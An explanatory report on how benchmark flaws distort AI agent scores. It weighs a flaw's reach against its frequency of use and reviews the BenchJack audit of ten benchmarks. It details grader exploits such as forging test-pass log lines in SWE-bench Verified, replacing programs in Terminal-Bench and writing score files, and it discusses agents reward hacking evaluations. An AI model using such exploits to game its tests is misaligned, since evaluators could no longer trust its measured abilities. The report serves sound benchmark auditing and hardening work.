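# Severity and reach of benchmark flaws: why one flaw that affects every task can outweigh many that affect one

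## What is a benchmark flaw, and what are its reach and severity?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers and companies use to measure what an AI system can do. Each task has a way of telling success from failure, and the benchmark's score is usually the share of tasks the system passed. A benchmark flaw is a defect in the tasks or the software around them that makes, or could make, the score differ from what the system would earn on the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

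A benchmark flaw can affect one task out of hundreds, or every task if it is in software they all use. Because the score is an average over tasks, many flaws that each affect one task may matter less than a single flaw that affects them all. Whether they do depends on facts that a list of bugs often leaves out, such as how easily an AI system could exploit each flaw and how often such systems do.

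### From a task to a score

Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser over many steps. The best-known format for software is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues started from about 90,000 proposed code changes. They kept those that fixed a problem a user had reported, changed the project's tests (the small programs that check whether code behaves as it should), and had at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it.

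Suppose one such task concerns a library for calendar dates. (The task is invented, but the steps are those of SWE-bench as evaluators now run it with agents.) A user complains that the function for counting the days between two dates is off by one whenever the period includes 29 February. The harness is the shared software that sets up tasks, runs the agent, calls the grader and records scores. For this task, it prepares an environment, which is a sealed-off workspace containing the library as it was before anyone fixed the bug. The agent receives the text of the complaint, searches the files, finds the function, tests it on a few dates, changes four lines and stops. It submits a patch, a file listing which lines to change and how.

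The grader, which some papers call a verifier, then decides whether the agent passed. Here it is a set of tests. In other benchmarks it is a script that inspects a website or a database, or a second language model acting as judge. The harness applies the patch and runs the test that used to fail on leap years, along with others that check whether the patch has broken anything else. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 of these extra tests per task. The task counts as resolved if the patch applies and every test passes, with no partial credit.

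The harness records the result, goes on to the next task, and at the end divides the number of resolved tasks by the total. An agent that resolves 300 of 500 tasks scores 60%. Evaluators often report a single figure like this, according to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) from NIST, the US government's standards institute. Agents do not behave the same way every time, so careful evaluators run several attempts per task and average over those too. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls each attempt a trial.

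Leaving tasks out of the total can also distort a score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that infrastructure problems led OpenAI to evaluate two of its models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the missing 23 were unusually hard or easy, leaving them out would shift the score by up to a few points.

When a benchmark tests an agent on an old bug in a date library, readers mostly want to know how the agent would do on other bugs. NIST accordingly separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A flaw can make conclusions about the wider population unreliable even when accuracy on the fixed set is calculated correctly.

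### False passes and false fails

In a 2025 post on cheating in agent evaluations, NIST describes the basic mismatch with a software example. The evaluator wants the agent to fix the issue, but the grader checks whether the code passes the unit tests. The two are usually equivalent.

A false pass gives the agent credit for work it has not done. If the tests for the date library check only one pair of dates, a patch that gets that pair right and every other leap year wrong will pass. The opposite error is a false fail, which denies credit for correct work. Suppose the tests also require an error message with specific wording that was not in the complaint. A correct patch with a differently worded message then fails. Anthropic gives a real example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where a task can ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check for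 it in one particular place.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, name two conditions for inferring skill from a score. Task validity means that an agent should be able to succeed at a task if and only if it has the target skill. Outcome validity means that a positive result from the grader should show that the task really succeeded. The test with a single pair of dates lacks outcome validity, because it passes code that still has the bug. If the human programmer's fix were left in a file the agent can read, the task would lack task validity, because an agent could repair the bug by copying the fix, without any debugging skill. Better tests would help in the first case but not in the second, where the tests are right to pass the repair.

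None of this depends on what the agent was trying to do. For measurement, according to NIST, what matters is that a solution violates the evaluator's intent. But that intent isn't always clear. Anthropic describes its model Claude Opus 4.5 finding a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task on τ2-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark. The model failed the task as written, although in Anthropic's view it had found the customer a better solution. Whether this was a false fail depends on whether the task was meant to test helping customers or following the expected procedure.

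Not everything that changes a score is a flaw. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, shifts results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. But an agent is a model plus a scaffold, so changing the scaffold makes a different agent, and the difference in scores may be real. It misleads only when someone compares the scores as if the models alone had produced them.

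### Reach, exploitability, realised effect and severity

Suppose a benchmark has 200 software tasks, and an agent would pass 100 of them if the benchmark had no flaws. The agent's honest pass rate is then 50%.

**Reach** is the share of tasks that a flaw affects. If one task has a mistyped expected value in its tests, the reach is 1 in 200, or 0.5%, and this is a single-task flaw. If 30 tasks load the same faulty database, the reach is 15%. If the agent can read a folder containing the answers to all 200 tasks, the reach is 100%, and this is an all-task flaw. (The term also covers flaws that come close to 100%.)

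**Exploitability** is how readily an agent can turn a flaw into credit it did not earn. The answer folder is highly exploitable if it sits in plain view. If the folder is encrypted and the key is left somewhere obscure on the same machine, the flaw still reaches 100% of tasks but is much less exploitable. Some flaws are not exploitable at all. For example, a grader that times out on correct but slow programs takes credit away, and no agent can gain from it. An auditor can measure exploitability by building an exploit and calculating its hack rate, which is the share of tasks it passes without doing the intended work.

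**Realised effect** is the change in a reported score that a flaw caused in actual runs. Suppose the agent opens the folder on 20 tasks and copies the answers, but would have solved 12 of those tasks anyway. The flaw then added only eight passes, raising the reported score from 50% to 54%. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar quantity, the score an agent obtained through a shortcut minus its score on the same task without the shortcut. Measuring this requires a comparison, such as a second run with the shortcut closed. Without one, an auditor can show that an agent used a flaw but not how much the flaw changed the score.

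**Severity** is a rating of how much harm a flaw can do to the score or to the conclusions people draw from it. An auditor might reasonably rate the open answer folder critical before any agent has opened it, since the next agent might, and rate the mistyped value minor. Even a small effect on scores can lead to a wrong conclusion. If two models are one point apart and a flaw adds two points to the weaker one only, the weaker model scores higher. NIST raises a similar concern that loopholes in effect penalise the models that keep closer to the intent of their instructions.

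Of the four, severity involves the most judgement, and auditors don't all define it the same way. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), by Tu, Wang and colleagues, presents an auditing tool that gives each finding a severity level and a separate confidence score. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present another tool, BenchJack, which uses four levels, from low to critical, to indicate how exploitable a flaw is. But when an agent merely has more permissions than its task requires, they rate the flaw by what it makes possible in combination with other flaws. A severity level may therefore describe either what a flaw does alone or what it contributes to.

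These properties vary separately. The answer folder has a reach of 100%, but if no agent opens it, its realised effect is zero. Now suppose one task's tests accept any submission. Every agent gets credit for that task, even one that does nothing, so the flaw is very easy to exploit and very regularly used, but on a benchmark of 200 tasks it can add at most half a percentage point to a score. Reach limits how much a flaw can change the score, since a flaw can't change the result of a task it doesn't affect, but the actual change may be smaller than that limit.

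Shao and colleagues build their method around this gap. They ask in turn whether a benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent exploited it, and whether the score then misled. The chain can stop at any point. An agent may never open an exposed file, may read it but not use it in the submitted work, or may copy from it and get no credit. They also allow for misleading scores without exploitation, because a broken scoring path can produce one even when the agent did nothing strategic.

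### Where a flaw sits and how many tasks it affects

A flaw may sit in a single task's wording, reference answer or tests, in a component that a group of tasks share, like the faulty database above, or in the harness. Its location often shows its reach. Wang and colleagues describe an example in MLE-bench, which sets agents machine-learning competitions. Each competition has its own measure of success, but the same piece of code runs all of these measures. It catches any error that occurs during scoring and records a missing score, which later code does not treat as a failure. The mistake takes up only a few lines, but every competition is scored through them.

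But a flaw's location does not always determine its reach. If the benchmark's builders wrote all 200 task descriptions from one template, and the template omits the name of the output file, the flaw is in the individual tasks but reaches all of them. A harness that stops every agent after an hour applies that limit to every task, but if only three of the 200 tasks need longer, the reach is 1.5%. Finding a flaw's reach means working out which results could change if somebody corrected it, and that requires looking at the tasks as well as the code.

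### Counting bugs

Suppose an audit finds 40 flaws in one 200-task benchmark and a single flaw in another. If each of the 40 flaws affects only one task, together they affect at most 40 tasks, and fewer if several fall on the same task. Some may cause false passes and others false fails, which partly cancel in the average, though the individual results are still wrong. The single flaw in the second benchmark may be the open answer folder, which can affect every task.

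The count also depends on how flaws are recorded. Wang and colleagues' program writes one line for each pairing of a task and a flaw, except that a flaw affecting all tasks uniformly gets a single line labeled "all_tasks". A check missing from an entire 200-task benchmark is therefore one entry, though listing it task by task would produce 200. Some recorded flaws also have no effect by themselves. In Wang and colleagues' example, unneeded internet access may be harmless if there is nothing useful to find online.

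Practitioners already think in roughly these terms. Epoch AI judges that an agent's environment typically has little impact on results, unless it is broken or the agent can hack a large percentage of the tasks. Based on an audit of ten benchmarks, Wang and colleagues write that even many task-specific bugs "barely move the headline hack rate", whereas one flaw that affects every task "could easily cause a hack rate explosion".

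Taken literally, that claim is about hack rates, and so about the score a purpose-built exploit can get. It doesn't cover the scores ordinary models get in ordinary runs. A broader and more interesting claim is that a few benchmark-wide flaws matter more than many local ones for the scores people read. That is true only if agents use the wide flaws fairly often, or if those flaws distort scores even when no agent exploits them. The local bugs must also be few enough, or spread evenly enough between the models being compared, that they don't change the conclusion.

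## How far can one flaw move a benchmark score?

On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a flaw that affects every task but that an agent uses in only one run out of twenty can raise the score as much as 25 single-task flaws that it uses every time. This figure is calculated from how many tasks a flaw affects, how often the agent uses it, and the honest pass rate. The calculations below are original to this report unless a source is cited. They leave out a good deal, so they are better for comparing flaws than for predicting scores.

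### False passes

Take a benchmark where every task counts equally and each run ends in a pass or a fail. Four numbers describe a flaw that produces false passes:

- r is its reach, the share of tasks it affects.
- u is the share of runs on those tasks in which the agent uses the flaw.
- e is the exploit's success rate, the chance of a pass when the agent uses it.
- p is the agent's honest pass rate on the affected tasks.

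On the affected tasks, the agent passes with probability e in a share u of its runs and with probability p in the rest. Its pass rate there is u × e + (1 − u) × p, which rearranges to p + u × (e − p). Without the flaw it would have been p. Results on the other tasks stay the same, so the expected change in the whole score is

r × u × (e − p)

Because the formula subtracts p, the same exploit does more for a weak agent than for a strong one.

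Shao and colleagues measured the equivalent of e − p in five cases where they had a fair comparison, and found values from 0.45 to 1.00. The lowest value came from Frontier Science, a set of science problems where agents could find the paper a problem came from. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.85, and the others averaged 0.40. The highest value came from a grader that gave full credit to an empty submission. Because these cases were chosen for having a comparison, they can't establish what is typical, but they show that e may be less than 1.

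The formula assumes, probably wrongly, that an agent is equally likely to use a flaw whether or not it could have solved the task. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to study cheating by coding agents, found far more cheating on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, though only nine of its problems were ambiguous. It also left open the possibility that cheating moves to harder tasks as models improve. If an agent exploits a flaw only where it would otherwise have failed, there is no p to subtract and the gain rises to r × u × e.

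### False fails

A grader that rejects correct work can take away only passes that the agent has earned. If it rejects a share d of the correct solutions on the affected tasks, the expected change is

−r × d × p

A flaw that rejects correct solutions lowers strong agents' scores the most. If it rejects 5% of correct solutions on every task, an agent that should pass 60% of the time loses 3 points, and one that should pass 90% of the time loses 4.5 points.

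Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, saw something like this when they repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The commonest defect was a mismatch between a task's instructions and its tests. They ran 19 agents on the old and new versions, and individual scores moved by up to 12 points. But the two weakest agents, both below 40%, did slightly worse on the repaired version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and accepting correct solutions to hard tasks does little for an agent that rarely produces one. (Some repairs also made the tests stricter.)

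Wrong answer keys in image recognition have a similar effect. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that about half the errors by the best of 103 models were on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer. Accepting corrected labels alongside the originals raised that model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. But wrong labels also give models credit for wrong answers. Where the study removed that credit as well, the model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

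One grader can both accept wrong answers and reject right ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the combined effect for a language model that judges answers. For a flaw that affects every task and an exploit that always works, the paper's formula is the sum of the two formulas above. Its example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. By the formula, a model that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24, but the better model is still ahead. On average, it will always stay ahead if the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates for both models.

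### One wide flaw against many narrow ones

SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, has 500 tasks. Suppose a benchmark has the same number of tasks, an agent's honest pass rate on it is 60% (p = 0.6), and exploits always work (e = 1).

| Flaw | Share of affected runs that use it | Points added on average | Most it could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| One single-task flaw | 100% | 0.08 | 0.2 |
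| 100 single-task flaws, on different tasks | 100% | 8 | 20 |
| One all-task flaw | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| One all-task flaw | 5% | 2 | 5 |
| One all-task flaw | 1% | 0.4 | 1 |

An agent that always exploits a flaw in one task is certain to pass that task, which it would otherwise have passed 60% of the time. The flaw therefore adds 0.4 of a task on average, or 0.08 points. If the agent would always have failed that task, the flaw adds the full 0.2 points. The last column shows this upper limit for each row, which is the gain if the agent uses the flaw only where it would have failed.

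How many single-task flaws does it take to match an all-task flaw? On a benchmark with N tasks, k fully used single-task flaws add (k/N) × (e − p), as long as they fall on different tasks. An all-task flaw that the agent uses in a share u of runs adds u × (e − p). The two are equal when

k = N × u

With 500 tasks and 5% use, the break-even number is 25. With 1% use it is only five.

The more tasks a benchmark has, the more single-task flaws it takes to move the score as much as one flaw that affects every task. NetArena, one of the ten benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, has 5,030 network-management tasks. If an agent used an all-task flaw in 5% of runs there, it would take about 250 single-task flaws, each exploited every time, to match the effect. On Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, it would take four or five. On FrontierSWE, which has 17, one single-task flaw would outweigh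 the all-task flaw.

The break-even number also depends on which tasks the narrow flaws affect. Ten flaws on tasks the agent would always fail add 2 points, the same as 25 flaws on ordinary tasks.

A shift of 2 points is hard to notice because it is slightly smaller than the typical random noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the square root of p(1 − p)/N as a rule of thumb for the noise in the difference between two models' scores with one run per task, which is about 2.2 points in this example. An evaluator who ran the benchmark once with the flaw and once without it could easily miss the effect.

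### The worst case

The highest score an agent could get without doing any of the intended work is the share of tasks with at least one exploitable flaw. Each task counts only once, because a second exploit on the same task doesn't raise the score any further.

Suppose the 500-task benchmark has one all-task flaw and 100 single-task flaws on different tasks, all fully exploitable. The worst case is 100%. Repairing all 100 single-task flaws leaves it at 100%, while repairing only the all-task flaw lowers it to 20%. If there were two all-task flaws, repairing only one of them would leave the worst case at 100%.

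The number of exploits can be a poor guide to how many tasks are affected. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), agents told to look for shortcuts produced 3,632 successful hacks, but on only 323 tasks, 16% of those tested. Many tasks had several distinct weaknesses. Flaws in shared code can also affect tasks that have flaws of their own. When Buchanan and colleagues sampled 34 tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index, they found that two bugs in shared grading code affected 13 tasks, some of which already had other defects.

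Missing one flaw that affects many tasks can make a worst-case estimate far too low. The hacking agents in the *Hardening* study broke 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, or 15%. Wang and colleagues, also working with 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, report a hack rate above 90%. Their tool could read the benchmark's code, while the agents in the *Hardening* study couldn't see the grader's code. The tool found that the benchmark did not properly separate the agent from the grader, a flaw that affected nearly every task. This flaw probably accounts for most of the difference.

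For the scores agents actually get, though, repairing the single-task flaws can matter more. Suppose the agent fully uses the 100 single-task flaws and uses the all-task flaw in 5% of its other runs. The single-task flaws add 8 points and the all-task flaw adds 1.6 on the remaining 400 tasks, for a total of 9.6. Repairing the single-task flaws reduces the total to 2 points, while repairing the all-task flaw reduces it only to 8. Which repair is more urgent depends on whether the maintainers are more worried about current scores or about what a more determined agent could do.

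### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Narrow flaws can also partly cancel out, because some raise the score and others lower it. Suppose the grader gets 50 of the 500 results wrong, and each error is equally likely to add a pass or remove one, independently of the others. The net error then has a standard deviation of √50, or about seven tasks, which is 1.4 points. With 5,000 tasks and the same 10% error rate, the standard deviation would be 0.45 points. But if a shared component makes all the errors go in the same direction, the score is wrong by 10 points at either size.

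*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark that uses a language model as judge, tested the effect of independent errors by flipping its judge's verdicts at random in 1,000 simulations. The ranking of models hardly changed, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't rule out a systematic bias in the judge.

Independent errors can still make a benchmark's ranking unreliable if there are enough of them. BIRD is a benchmark for turning plain-language questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026) estimates an error rate of 37% in BIRD's development set and concludes that the resulting ranking can't reliably separate the top system from the next 20.

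The assumption that errors add and remove passes equally often is also a strong one. If errors reverse results at random, they remove more passes than they add whenever the agent passes more than half its tasks. At a true pass rate of 60%, reversing a random 10% of results lowers the expected score by 2 percentage points, however many tasks there are. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed the tasks its audit had flagged in five benchmarks, and the average model score rose on all five. This suggests that flaws in those tasks produced more wrongly failed results than wrongly passed ones, although the flagged tasks may also just be harder.

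Many errors fall between independent and fully shared. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) deals with this problem for related questions. If ten questions concern one passage, a model that misreads it may get all ten wrong, so they give less information than ten unrelated questions would. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term to the usual variance for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when the two results tend to go together. This made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but about 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

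Grading errors that come from a shared component behave in the same way. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to model evaluation, gives the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

1 + ρ × (n − 1)

n is the average group size and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 50 errors fall into groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5 and the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 3.3 points. If all 50 are in one group and always move the score in the same direction, the factor is 50 and the standard deviation is 10 points, the size of the fully shared error.

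Adding tasks doesn't reduce an error that every task shares, and it can make the result look more certain than it is. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Messing replaced the people with language models as judges, and took the average over three judges and five prompts as the target. With 100 matches, an ordinary 95% confidence interval from one judge and one prompt contained the target reasonably often. With 2,000 matches, it did so only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the result from that one judge and prompt.

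### When a flaw changes the order

Suppose model A has an honest pass rate of 60% and never uses exploits. Model B has an honest pass rate of 55%, but it uses an all-task flaw in 15% of its runs, and the exploit always works. B's expected score is 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 0.6175, or 61.75%, so the weaker model comes out ahead. Any rate of use above 11.1% would have been enough. (That is A's lead of 5 points divided by B's honest failure rate of 45%.)

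If A had also used the flaw in 15% of its runs, it would have scored 66% and kept its lead. The reversal happens because the models differ in how often they exploit the flaw. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) compared successive releases and found that real models also differ in this.

Single-task flaws can also put B ahead of A, but it takes many of them. If only B exploited them, and did so every time, it would need 56 such flaws on ordinary tasks to overtake A, or 26 on tasks it would otherwise always fail. If both models exploited them equally, A would stay ahead.

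False fails can have the same effect without any exploitation. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined nine models that a public leaderboard had run on an airline customer service benchmark, each with two scaffolds. The grader ran only if a conversation ended in a particular way, and the harness recorded every other conversation as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of conversations with a scaffold built for the benchmark, but on only 51% with a general-purpose scaffold.

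When Liu graded the missing conversations, the general scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and a 13-point gap between the scaffolds became a tie. In the formula, d had been about 30% for the general scaffold and close to zero for the other. Of the 351 pairwise orderings among 27 runs, 48 reversed. But when the two scaffolds were compared model by model, their order reversed for only one of the nine models.

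### Weighted and grouped tasks

If some tasks count for more than others, r becomes the affected tasks' share of the total weight. An all-task flaw has a reach of 100% under any weighting, but the reach of a single-task flaw can change a lot. Suppose a benchmark sorts its 500 tasks into ten categories and averages the ten category scores. A task in a category of only ten then makes up 1% of the overall score instead of 0.2%, so a flaw in that task could add up to 1 point instead of 0.2. Half as many such flaws as before, or fewer, might be enough to change a ranking. Liu cites an earlier paper, *Rollout Cards*, which found that rankings could reverse when the same recorded runs were reported under a different rule.

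A flaw can also have a different reach for each score a benchmark reports. AgentBench combines several kinds of task, and Wang and colleagues' exploit worked on every task in its database subset. For someone who reads only the database score, this flaw affects every task.

A benchmark might also give credit for a group of tasks only if the agent passes all of them, which makes false fails much more harmful than false passes. If each group has five tasks and the agent has an independent 60% chance of passing each one under correct grading, it earns credit for 7.8% of groups. A task that is always marked as passed raises its group's chance of credit to 13%, and one that is always marked as failed lowers it to zero.

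## Why do a few flaws reach every task, and what did an audit of ten benchmarks find?

Benchmark builders usually write their tasks one at a time, but they use the same software to run every agent, store every answer and record every score. If that software relies on something it shouldn't, the mistake affects every task. Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from an audit Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. With their tool BenchJack, they found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and then built an exploit for each benchmark. On nine of the ten, the exploit got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks.

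### How the audit worked

BenchJack is a program that guides a coding agent through a security review of a benchmark. The published results used Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent. Wang and colleagues looked at past incidents in which models had scored points without doing the work, and sorted the causes into eight classes of flaw. BenchJack checks other benchmarks for these classes.

The auditing agent first maps the harness. It reads the benchmark's code to find where an evaluation starts, which functions compute the score, where the reference answers are, and whether a language model acts as judge. Above all, it looks for places where something the evaluated agent produced enters the grader, since the grader can go wrong at any of them. It also lists every task by its identifier so that it can later match flaws to tasks.

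The auditing agent then scans for the eight classes of flaw, reports each one as present, absent or uncertain, and cites the file and line. For each flaw, it records a severity level and the affected tasks, or "all_tasks" if the flaw affects every task.

In the third stage, the auditing agent builds an exploit and runs it. This makes the hack rates more credible, because flaws that look serious in the code sometimes can't be exploited. The exploit usually replaces the language model with scripted replies, so a pass can't come from the model's skill.

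Without rules this exercise would be pointless, because anyone who can edit a grader can get 100%. Wang and colleagues required each exploit to start the benchmark the official way, with a normal agent harness. It couldn't change any of the benchmark's files before the run began, so all interference had to come through the agent's own actions. The agent could have no more tools than the benchmark's example agents have. The exploit couldn't use memorised answers or depend on a mistake by the person running the evaluation. A second pass then checked each exploit against these rules and listed only the tasks that the exploit had really passed.

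The auditing agent could read the grader's source code, unlike the agents in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. This advantage may be more realistic than it sounds. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), who present a more secure grading system in *Who Grades the Agent?*, assume that an agent may already know how a benchmark grades its work. Much grading code is public, so it could be in the agent's training data or on a website the agent can visit.

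### Eight kinds of design error

Six of the ten benchmarks test programming in some form: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro (731 further software tasks), FrontierSWE, MLE-bench, SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench. OSWorld tests using a desktop computer, WebArena tests using websites, NetArena tests managing networks, and AgentBench tests a mixture. The last column of this table lists the benchmarks where Wang and colleagues name the class as a major flaw, meaning one that directly made the exploit possible.

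| Class of flaw | The design error | Major flaw in |
|---|---|---|
| Missing isolation | The agent and the grader share files, processes or a whole environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers within reach | The agent can read the reference answers or reconstruct them | MLE-bench, WebArena |
| Running untrusted input | The grader runs text from the agent as program code | NetArena, AgentBench |
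| Unprotected judge | The agent's answer goes into a judging model's instructions with nothing to mark it off | None |
| Loose matching | The grader accepts any answer that contains the expected text | WebArena |
| Gaps in scoring logic | A check never runs, or an error counts as a success | MLE-bench |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the agent's own code could have written | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
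| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than its tasks require | None |

The classes overlap. The table lists SWE-bench Verified under untrusted output, but Wang and colleagues also use it as their worked example of missing isolation, and they add gaps in scoring logic in their detailed account of the exploit. Each label describes part of the same problem, so a count of flaws by class depends a good deal on which label the auditor chose.

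The severity levels also need care, because a language model assigned them and they are closer to an informed opinion than to a measurement. Flaws that involve running untrusted input were rated the most critical, while unprotected judges and loose matching were towards the mild end.

The scan probably also missed many flaws. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) ran BenchJack's scan, without the exploit stage, on tasks from three benchmarks where people had already worked out how agents had cheated. They ran it five times and pooled the findings. On ClawsBench, whose 12 tasks are all variants of one environment, the scan found every link in 94% of the known exploits. The figure was 25% on SkillsBench and 23% on Terminal-Bench 3. Many findings were too general to match to any particular exploit. The kinds of flaw found in repeated scans of SkillsBench overlapped by only 63% on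 average.

Zheng and colleagues compared BenchJack with a competing tool of their own and had to translate its findings into their own categories, so they may have given it too little credit. Two of them had also worked on BenchJack, so they had no obvious reason to treat it harshly. Even so, 219 is best understood as the number of flaws that one tool reported, which could be well below the number that exist. A working exploit is much firmer evidence, because it holds regardless of what else the scan missed.

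### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how reasonable-looking choices can create a flaw that affects every task. In the earlier invented task about the date library, the agent has submitted its patch, and the harness has to check whether the 29 February bug is gone.

According to its documentation, SWE-bench provides "isolated evaluation for each task". Isolating the tasks from each other prevents a patch to the date library from interfering with another project's grading, but the patch can still interfere with the tests used to grade it.

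Complete separation would be difficult, because the obvious way to check whether the new function counts days correctly is to run it. The harness restores the official test files before the tests start, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. However, it leaves other files that the patch added, and the testing program automatically loads some kinds of file when it starts. Code from the patch can therefore run in the same process as the tests and change the reported results.

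The other mistake is that the harness determines the outcome by searching a log of everything printed during the run for lines in the format of a passed test. Any code running in that environment can print such a line. Houlamy and colleagues report that the harness's own code includes a comment acknowledging this, but that the harness catches forged lines only if the test command also ends with an error.

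The harness also had smaller errors of the same kind. If it found a saved report for a task, it treated the task as already graded and skipped the run. If the expected part of the log contained no results, it searched the rest of the log for them. In both cases, a more cautious design would have recorded a failure.

BenchJack's exploit submitted the same patch for all 500 tasks, and the official grading software marked all 500 as resolved. An exploit for the shared grading software requires no knowledge of the individual tasks. By contrast, if the tests for the date library check only one pair of dates, an agent has to notice that weakness while working on that task, and the discovery doesn't help with the next one.

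An honest agent's score is unaffected because its patch changes the date function and does not change how results are reported. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show ordinary models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some exploits might be hard for a model to devise.

### What the tasks share

Terminal-Bench has a more direct form of the same problem. The agent works in a container, a sealed-off environment on a larger machine, and the harness later copies the tests into that container and runs them there. The tests depend on programs installed in the container, and an agent with full administrator rights could have replaced any of them by then. SkillsBench and FrontierSWE also let the agent and the grader share an environment.

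Builders do this because many command-line tasks ask the agent to leave a machine in a certain state, with a server running or a package installed, and the easiest place to check is the machine itself. When Houlamy and colleagues tried to move existing tasks to a system with separate grading, they succeeded with 112 of 113 tasks from DeepSWE, where agents submit code changes, but only 68 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Of the other 21, they excluded 14 because their system doesn't support what the tasks need, such as a running service, special privileges or a speed target.

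Much of the exposure comes from running the agent and the grader in the same environment. Zheng and colleagues checked which exploits from recorded runs would have been impossible with a separate grading environment. In four of their seven failure categories, separation alone would have removed the problem in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. These four cover what the agent can see, what it can change, how its work reaches the grader and where the score comes from. Separation made no difference where graders treat an error as a pass or tests don't capture what the task is about.

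A stronger sandbox wouldn't do the same job. A sandbox keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer, but here the grader is inside the sandbox too. Houlamy and colleagues point out that these exploits use access the benchmark gives the agent.

A benchmark can also expose all its answers at once. MLE-bench builds its tasks from public machine-learning competitions, splitting each one's labelled data into a training set and a hidden test set. The preparation scripts make the same split every time, so anyone with the public data can work out the hidden answers, even if the file containing them is locked. Each competition has its own script, but the builders repeated this mistake in nearly all of them. WebArena stored its reference answers on the machine where the agent's browser ran, and the browser could open local files. NetArena's public code repository contained 5,000 questions and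 their answers.

Finally, many graders run or accept whatever the agent submits. In most of NetArena's tasks, the agent answers a question about a computer network by writing a short program, which the grader runs inside its own process. The program can therefore alter the function that compares answers, and the change stays in place for later questions. FrontierSWE's harness reads each score from a file in a folder that the agent could write to, without checking who wrote the file.

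Other audits support this. Shao and colleagues examined the AutoLab benchmark and traced the flaws in 19 of its 24 exposed tasks to hidden state or the evaluation pipeline. These are two related kinds of cause, not necessarily a single flaw. Houlamy and colleagues wrote 429 attacks while converting tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, and the original graders accepted 230 of them, or 54%. This is a share of attacks, not tasks, so it isn't comparable with BenchJack's hack rates, but it comes from a separate team and includes a benchmark that BenchJack didn't cover.

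Hao Wang, the Berkeley doctoral student who led the BenchJack work, thinks the underlying cause is a lack of design. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) quotes him as saying that traditional software projects had explicit stages for designing a system, and that "a lot of current agent benchmarks ignore those stages entirely". This seems plausible for the flaws above, because most of them are hard to see in any single line of code but obvious in a diagram of what each component can write to.

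### What the exploits scored

The counts below come from Wang and colleagues' detailed accounts of the ten exploits. They describe the benchmarks before any repairs.

| Benchmark | Tasks passed by the exploit | Hack rate | What the grader wrongly relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 100% | Test results that the submitted code could forge |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 100% | Grading files that the submitted code could replace |
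| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 100% | A score file the agent could write |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 100% | Installed programs the agent could replace |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 100% | Text and files from the agent's own computer |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 100% | The secrecy of answers that the browser could open |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 99.4% | Agent code running inside the grader |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 98.7% | The secrecy of answers that anyone could reconstruct |
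| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 89.8% | Test programs the agent could replace |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 33.2% | Agent text that the grader ran as code |

AgentBench is the exception because its five kinds of task have less in common, and the exploit for the database tasks did not work on the other four.

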